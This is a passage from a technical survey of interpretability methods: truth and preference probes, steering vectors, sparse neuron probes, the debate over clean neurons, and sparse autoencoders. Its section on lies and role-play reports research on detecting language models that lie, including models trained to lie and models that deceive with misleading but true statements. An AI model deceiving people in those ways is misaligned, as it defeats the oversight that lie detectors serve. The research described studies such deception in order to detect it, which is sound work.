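In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied heavily on phrasing. Some alarming words also led the probes to label harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful.

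The probes also did badly on harmful prompts from new datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B with the BeaverTailsEval dataset classified 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench as harmful. These figures probably make the directions look worse than they are, because a misplaced cut-off alone can produce low accuracy when every test prompt is harmful. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether these prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 99.8% of the time. The models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the training data had led the probes to learn something other than harmfulness.

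### Held-out topics and changed preferences

Another control is to leave one topic out of the training data and test the probe on it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on Gemma-3-27B, applies this control to a probe for the model's task preferences, as defined by its own choices. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose one to complete. From these choices, the report computes a utility μ for each of 10,000 tasks, such that the model picks task A over task B with probability Φ(μ_A − μ_B). A difference of 1 means the model picks A 84% of the time. A ridge regression then predicts a task's utility from the activation just before the model's reply.

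On new tasks, the predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.86. The model liked mathematics and disliked harmful requests, so the probe could have achieved much of this correlation by recognising the topic. But when the probe was trained on 11 of the 12 topics and tested on the twelfth, the correlation was still 0.82. In the same test, a probe on sentence embeddings, which represent only the text of the task, reached 0.35, and a probe on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, reached 0.63. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, reports similar correlations with 14 topics (0.87, and 0.83 on the held-out topic). Its probes also outperformed a much stronger text encoder, and the results held in Qwen-3.5-122B.

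Testing a probe on a held-out topic can't rule out that it relies on a cue all topics share, such as how difficult a task looks. That requires changing the preference while keeping the task the same. The early report does so with instructions such as "You hate cheese". For tasks about the subject of the instruction, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless replies. The probe scored the harmful replies 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones under the normal assistant, but 1.2 points higher under the evil character. A probe on the text encoder, given the same conversations, scored the harmful replies lower in both cases. These results are better evidence than the held-out topic tests that the direction follows what the model currently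 favours.

The direction may still track something broader than preference. It also separated true from false statements by 1.9 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction generalises, but it could equally mean that the direction is a general bad-to-good axis and "preference" is too narrow a name for it.

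### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have argued longest over truth, partly because so many other properties correlate with it. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to separate truth from some of these properties. Besides the statements about cities, they wrote statements about Spanish words and about which of two numbers is larger, the opposites of these statements, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also made a control dataset of text that states no facts, in which the last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely.

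In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a probe trained only on number comparisons was right about over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. These statements differ from the training data in both subject and sentence pattern, so surface cues can't easily explain the result. Probes trained on the control dataset did well where true statements were likely text but worse than chance where they were unlikely, so the truth probes must have detected more than how likely the text was.

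In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network that reads the activations of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probe classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. When they inserted "not" into the facts, its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53%. They concluded that the probe had probably learned some property that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere.

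A score below chance is informative, because it means that the probe tended to give a statement and its negation the same label. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

h ≈ m + y·g + y·s·r,

where m is the average activation for the topic, y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector r points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

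In affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is then proportional to g + r, so a mean difference computed from them alone gives that direction. In negated statements, it is proportional to g − r. How well the first direction separates negated statements depends on the dot product

(g + r)·(g − r) = ‖g‖² − ‖r‖².

If g and r have the same length, this is zero, and the direction can't separate true from false negated statements. If g has length 1 and r has length 1.2, the result is −0.44, and the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones. An equal mix of both kinds of statement gives the average of g + r and g − r, which is g.

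This would also explain an odd result that Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B. The truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12 and aligned later. This pattern would arise if r is longer than g at first and g later becomes longer than r. The vector r may have little to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that the model represents how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Such a feature would correlate positively with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively once "not" is inserted.

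In LLaMA-3-8B, g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. It also worked on topics left out of the training data, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on statements in German. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. A classifier built on these directions reached 94% accuracy on factual statements and, without further training, on lies the model told in more realistic situations.

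So the probes failed on negated statements because of their training data, which researchers can fix. But Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection still applies. Researchers can only train probes on statements they can label confidently, and in such a set "true", "commonly believed" and "easily verified online" describe nearly the same statements. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish these properties using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

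### Lies, role-play and misleading truths

Much of the recent work asks whether truth probes can catch a model that lies, which requires the activations to represent what the model believes while it says something else. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The paper also tested models trained to lie, after checking that they believed the opposite of what they said, which many earlier test models had not. On these models, the activation probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That result is partly circular, because the check favoured models whose beliefs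 showed in their reasoning.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on role-played characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures. One of the probes was trained on the kinds of statements used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues. The probes differ mainly in their training texts, so the paper largely tests how much the choice of examples limits a probe.

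Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A two-way probe also has to label a statement true or false even when the model has no information about whether it is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind earlier truth probes and proposes one with more than two classes.

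A lie detector should also do better than simply asking the model. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even counting lies it had been trained to tell.

### Does pushing along the axis change the output?

All the controls so far test whether the activations contain information about the concept. Levinstein and Herrmann, following work by Harding, set two further conditions for saying that a model represents a property. The model must use the pattern of activations for its task, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. Researchers usually test the first condition by steering.

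Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and added a probe's truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means that it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, taken from statements about cities and their negations, had an effect of 0.85. Logistic regression on the same statements had an effect of 0.33 and contrast-consistent search 0.31, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller (0.81, 0.61 and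 0.55, respectively).

But an axis can change the right output without representing the concept it is named after. The mean difference between likely and unlikely text isn't a truth axis, yet it had an effect of 0.70 in the smaller model. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so pushing towards "likely" may do almost the same as pushing towards "true".

To check whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect, researchers can steer with a random direction of the same length. In the early report on preferences, researchers took pairs of tasks between which Gemma was undecided, then added the probe's direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. This shifted Gemma's choices by about 17%, while random directions shifted them by about −1% on average. Gilg and colleagues got a far larger effect by steering at layer 23, where the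 probability of choosing the favoured task went from 0.01 at one extreme to 0.99 at the other. A random direction again had no effect. The best layer for changing the preference was different from the best layer for reading it, since their probe generalised best at layer 32.

Random directions do sometimes change a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models questions about obscure facts, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and steered them towards that answer. When a model's wrong answers to a question varied, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came from disturbing answers that were already unstable. When a model consistently repeated the same wrong answer, steering raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points.

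### Reading and steering at equal side effects

Pushing harder along a steering direction usually does more, including more damage, so any comparison between directions has to account for strength. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the strengths that produced equal, small side effects. They measured side effects as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

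They tested 14 directions in the ridge family, ranging from near the Fisher direction to the mean difference, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive over negative words after a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". In the results, τ is the average within-class variance.

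The best probes were near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the range of directions within one standard error of the best. Its last two columns show how strongly the best steering direction worked, where 1 means as strongly as the mean difference. This direction was chosen on one half of the test data and tested on the other half.

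| Concept | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect relative to mean difference | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
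| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59.

We can explain most of the pattern with a simple approximation in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the model's answer. The best probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of a push along a probe would go into directions that don't affect the answer. The side-effect budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probes as along the mean difference, which isn't enough to make up for this loss. For example, with a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, the predicted effect is 0.42 times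 that of the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in all six cases.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, mostly because the directions were computed on different texts from those being steered. Sadeghi and Becker computed them from the first 120 words of each review but steered after the first 24 words plus the closing phrase. The mean difference therefore described how positive and negative activations differ at the end of a long extract rather than at the token where they steered. When they computed the directions at that token, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. A plausible reason is that the original mean difference included some variation peculiar to long extracts, which a moderate covariance correction removed. But the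 matched texts were also shorter, and no experiment separated the effect of matching from the effect of length.

The figure of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is misleading in the opposite way. Matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference to about a third, so the intermediate direction looks good mainly because the mean difference got worse. The exact best direction also changed when they rotated the activations towards the direction instead of adding it. But the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. This held with matched texts, and also under rotation wherever rotation allowed a comparison.

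This is consistent with the strong steering that Gilg and colleagues got from a probe. They didn't compare the probe's direction with a mean-difference direction at equal side effects, so a better steering direction for preferences may well exist.

### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Even the mean difference doesn't steer every behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested a mean-difference vector for each of 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector came from 250 questions with two possible answers, one that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. Some vectors worked on nearly every new question, but others had little effect on average and pushed many answers the wrong way.

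Agreement among the individual pairs best distinguished the two groups. Suppose that two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. That direction describes the difference in a typical pair only in the first set. Across the 36 behaviours, a higher average cosine went with larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

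Checking agreement takes little compute and can be done before any steering. Agreement also determines how many examples are needed, since vectors for steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer examples. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector computed from 500. The 150 pairs were drawn from the same 500, which somewhat inflates the similarity.

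Braun also tested seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The formats gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered about equally well overall and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun attributes the difficulty to the model not representing such behaviours along a single line, though the experiments don't test this directly.

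Steering also worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were further apart along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Braun compared different behaviours, using the same formula for each, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for one concept and found that the direction with the best separation isn't the best one for steering. The two findings are compatible. A well-separated mean difference is a sign that a concept can be steered, but tilting the direction to improve the separation further makes the steering worse. Braun's evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and from questions with two fixed answers, so it is an open question whether agreement between pairs also predicts steering in longer, free-form replies.

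## Do single neurons line up with semantic axes?

The axes described so far spread their weight over thousands of coordinates. A single neuron also defines a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. If one neuron ordered texts by sentiment as well as a trained probe does, a researcher could search the neurons for the axis instead of choosing between the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant or a direction between them. Superposition is a reason to doubt that this often works, and sparse probes can measure how close it comes to working.

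### Probes that use only k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on MLP neurons and varied k. If the probe's score is already high at k = 1 and hardly rises after that, one neuron carries nearly all the information about the property that a linear probe can use. If the score rises slowly as k increases, the property is spread over many neurons.

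Choosing the neurons is hard. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs, 167 billion triples and 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of five. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Taking the k neurons that do best individually doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose neuron A fires for Python code but also for any text with many brackets, B is nearly a copy of A, and C fires only for brackets, equally often in Python and in other text. C can't distinguish Python from other text by itself, so individual ranking would miss it, but subtracting it from A removes much of A's noise.

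We can quantify this with the d′ formula above. Suppose each neuron has a variance of 1 within each class. The gap between the class averages is 2 for A, 1.8 for B and 0 for C, and within each class A correlates at 0.95 with B and at 0.8 with C. The best probe on A and B has a d′ of 2.03 and an AUROC of 0.92, hardly better than A alone, which has a d′ of 2. The best probe on A and C has a d′ of 3.33 and an AUROC of 0.99.

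The simplest selection rule scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations on positive and negative examples, then keeps the k highest. Another rule uses mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can find neurons that the averages miss. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half the positive examples, 2 on the other half, and 1 on all negative examples has the same average on both classes, yet it identifies the label perfectly. A linear probe can't use this neuron to separate the classes, because no single cut-off separates 1 from both 0 and 2. Both rules look at one neuron at a time, so both would pick A and B and give C a score of zero.

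The L1 rule fits one probe on all the neurons at once. It replaces the penalty on the squared length of w in logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, α Σ|wᵢ|, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. It then selects the k neurons with the largest weights. This rule can select C because the fit takes A into account.

Gurnee and colleagues added two more rules for choosing neurons. In adaptive thresholding, they fit a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, refitted the probe on those, and repeated this with smaller and smaller k. In optimal sparse probing, they solved for the best set of k neurons exactly, using a cutting-plane algorithm. It lowers an upper bound on how well any k neurons could do until the best set found so far reaches that bound, which is practical only for small k. To save computation, both methods first keep only the neurons with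 the largest mean differences, so even the exact method could discard C before the search begins. Under every rule, a new logistic regression on the k chosen neurons sets the final weights.

### The negative examples decide what the probe finds

Suppose we want the neuron for "is a politician". If the dataset contains only names of politicians and other people, the best neuron may be one that fires for all political content, including "The Democratic Party", because the dataset has no political text other than politicians' names. If we compare politicians' names with random tokens, the best neuron may be one that fires for any person, since few random tokens are names of people who aren't politicians. To rule out both neurons, we need negative examples that include other people's names and political text that names nobody. Every other property that correlates with being a politician needs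 its own negative examples.

A related problem arises with properties of whole passages, such as their language. To find a neuron for French, one can average each neuron's activation over each passage and train a probe on the averages. But a neuron that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs both have higher averages on French passages, so the probe can't distinguish them from a neuron that fires on French in general.

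Precision and recall help to detect such mismatches. Precision is the share of the tokens a probe fires on that are positive, and recall is the share of the positive tokens that it fires on. Suppose a test set has 100 French tokens and 900 others. A probe that fires on 40 of the French tokens and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, which suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than French. A probe that fires on all 100 French tokens and 100 others has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the neuron may represent something broader, or several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.57 for the first probe and 0.67 for the second.

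### What sparse probes found in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included a word's part of speech, the language of a passage, the programming language of a file and the occupation of a named person.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" found many neurons in early layers that each fire on a large set of unrelated words and short phrases. No single neuron there picked out the compound "social security", but a weighted sum of several did, because each neuron responded to a different set of other phrases. The combination of large input weights and negative biases was also much more pronounced in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest, which suggests superposition. In toy models, this combination suppresses the weak interference from overlapping features, because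 a neuron then fires only when its input is strong.

In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that no available method could establish this conclusively. Doing so would require checking every kind of text that might activate the neuron.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the pattern varied by property. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others had one neuron in a small model and several more specific ones in a larger model. Many didn't change, or changed without a clear pattern. So the neuron for a property in a small model may not have a counterpart in a larger one.

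### Why neurons are special and residual coordinates need not be

All these probes read MLP neurons because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the network would compute something different if the function were applied along other axes. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The residual stream's coordinates are not a privileged basis, because no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time.

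In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in LLaMA-3.1-8B that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the scores for "are" and "is", kept the top k, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains, after subtracting from both the difference left when every unit is replaced. If the difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with every unit replaced, and 3.9 with only the chosen units kept, the faithfulness is (3.9 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.97. They also tried replacing only the chosen units, which should eliminate the difference.

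Using neurons required about 100 times fewer units than using the coordinates of the MLP's output, although only one matrix multiplication separates the two. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token where it mattered. This matched the number of features needed from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The match depended on the ranking method, since the neurons had done somewhat worse than the autoencoders with the older one.

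In another experiment, they traced how the model gets from a city to the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, such as from Dallas to Texas, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. Both results show that a few neurons can control a particular computation, but not that those neurons do nothing else, because each search covered only one task.

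### Do the same units appear in different models?

A neuron whose meaning is an accident of training is unlikely to have a match in a second model trained from a different random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

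de Varda and colleagues asked a less demanding question about the residual stream: do its coordinates match across models any better than randomly chosen axes would? They studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three were Mamba models, which use a different architecture without attention.

Suppose one coordinate of model X tracks whether a sentence is plural and another tracks its sentiment, with equal variance and no correlation. A coordinate in model Y also tracks the plural, so its best match in X has a correlation of 1. If we rotate X's axes by 45 degrees, each new axis is an equal mixture of plural and sentiment, and the best correlation falls to 0.71. The rotation doesn't change the distances between sentences in X, so the drop can only come from the choice of axes. If the original axes had been arbitrary, a random rotation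 would not change the best correlation on average.

For the real comparison, they ran 627 sentences through the models and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token and any final punctuation because their activations were often orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another model, then measured each pair's correlation on the remaining sentences.

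Averaged over all pairs of models, the correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference before rounding was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two Pythia models that differed only in their training seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but a random rotation lowered it by about as much as for other pairs.

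The effect is small, though. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance in a coordinate, and 0.25 for about 6%. The 0.25 also illustrates a general problem with neuron matching. With hundreds or thousands of axes to choose from, even a randomly rotated model has one that correlates noticeably with almost any target, so a match is weak evidence of alignment without a comparison to rotated axes.

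### Partially canonical axes

De Varda and colleagues then replaced the second model with linguistic properties and looked for the single coordinate that best tracked each property. They tested random rotations and also used gradient descent to find the rotation that gave the best match. In the table, the gain is the correlation with the original axes minus the correlation after a random rotation, averaged over the models.

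| Property | Gain over random rotation | Models with a gain | Correlation after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Words' ratings for sight, sound and other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Words' ratings for pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

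The fewest models showed a gain in the last row, which includes a bad-to-good axis for words. In every row, the original axes fell far short of the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they match other models and nameable properties better than arbitrary axes do, but much less well than the best rotation does.

The figures in the last column come from one rotation fitted to all the properties at once, so the shortfall isn't caused by having to use the same axes for several properties. This result isn't very surprising, because the five rows contain only 23 separate targets and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a different axis for each. We can't infer from it that some rotation would give every property the model represents its own axis, especially if the model represents more properties than it has dimensions.

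They also matched coordinates to brain activity, recorded by fMRI while people read the same sentences. Across all the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that respond to language, the correlations in one experiment were 0.037 after a random rotation, 0.044 with the original axes and 0.057 after the best rotation. In the other experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the original axes were about a third of the way from random to the best possible, which was the closest they came to the optimum, but all these correlations are tiny.

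Probes were also sparser with the original axes. De Varda and colleagues fitted ridge regressions from the activations to the linguistic properties and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In all 12 models, kurtosis was higher with the original axes than after random rotations. A few coordinates therefore carry more of each property than they would if the axes were arbitrary, but one coordinate may not be enough.

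Most of the advantage of the original axes comes from training. In pairs of small Pythia models, it was 0.003 at random initialisation, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end of training. Most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. A possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates individually. A residual coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons may then also take on some of their meaning. De Varda and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

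### The dispute over clean neurons

The partially canonical axes are in the residual stream. Whether MLP neurons are cleaner became a public dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for most apparently mixed neurons. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

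A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive in some texts and strongly negative in others. Counting poles separately raises the share of clean units, because a neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Such a neuron isn't a semantic axis, since its two ends aren't opposites, but some neurons do have opposite ends. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as a mixture of unrelated things. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction, which would make it an axis from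 round to pointed.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains why the three strings share a neuron, but the neuron is still a poor detector of any one of them, so someone looking for an axis would have the same problem as with an arbitrary mixture.

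The 90% figure has been compared with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that a 2023 OpenAI project, also started by Cammarata, could interpret. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a better comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL itself. That model's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

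Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2023 study of Pythia, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that even if we understand some of what a neuron does, it's hard to guarantee that we haven't missed a role it plays in combination with others.

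A description written after looking at a neuron's examples can nearly always be stretched to fit them, so it should be tested on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay. Given a neuron's description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description of only the neuron's main topic would usually pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

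Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, at least when judged by the model's average performance. They conclude that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, but that some really are mixtures.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

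Some of the disagreement arises because people can interpret a neuron by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the model. The MLP's second matrix contains one fixed vector for each neuron, and the neuron adds that vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has its own direction in the residual stream, much like a steering vector that the model applies in some contexts.

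Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. One neuron in LLaMA-3.1-8B is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, since the answers are John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons could still fire on many unrelated inputs, so this doesn't settle the argument between Cammarata and Nanda about what a neuron responds to. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

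Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it is narrower than the MLP layers and carries information for every later layer, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This would fit both the residual axes that fall far short of the best rotation and the neurons that Cammarata finds clean. It fits less well with the mixed neurons in Pythia's early layers, unless those neurons have a common theme that nobody looked for in 2023.

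Architecture may matter too. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used k-sparse probes on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many smaller MLPs. They found that neurons in these models mix fewer concepts than neurons in ordinary ones, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts. Cammarata had found the two kinds of model roughly similar. The two methods could easily give different results, because sparse probing tests how few neurons are enough to detect each property on a list, while Cammarata looks at how many functions a given neuron has.

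### Many clean neurons for one broad axis

Even if every neuron responded to exactly one feature, there might still be no single neuron for a broad property such as sentiment. One neuron that Cammarata describes tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Suppose that a layer has 50 neurons this specific, that each fires on a different 2% of positive reviews, and that none fires on negative ones. Each neuron has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.02 and its AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance. The sum of all 50 separates the reviews perfectly. The sentiment axis would then be a direction that isn't close to any single neuron, and a 1-sparse probe would fail for a reason unrelated to superposition.

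This may be more common in larger models. Cammarata says larger models learn narrower neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues found that some properties split across more specific neurons as models grew. Narrower neurons are easier to describe, but it takes more of them to cover a broad property.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between neurons and trained axes. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using the texts that activate each neuron most and the effect of its output vector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors, however, worked about as well as trained methods. A few well-chosen neurons can therefore steer a model towards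 a concept even when they miss many of the texts in which it appears.

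## Do sparse autoencoders find better or more stable axes?

The methods described so far start either from a property that a researcher has named or from the model's individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions, often tens of thousands, from unlabeled activations. If those directions are the ones the model uses, a probe built on them should need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar text. A second SAE trained on the same activations should also learn the same directions.

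### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

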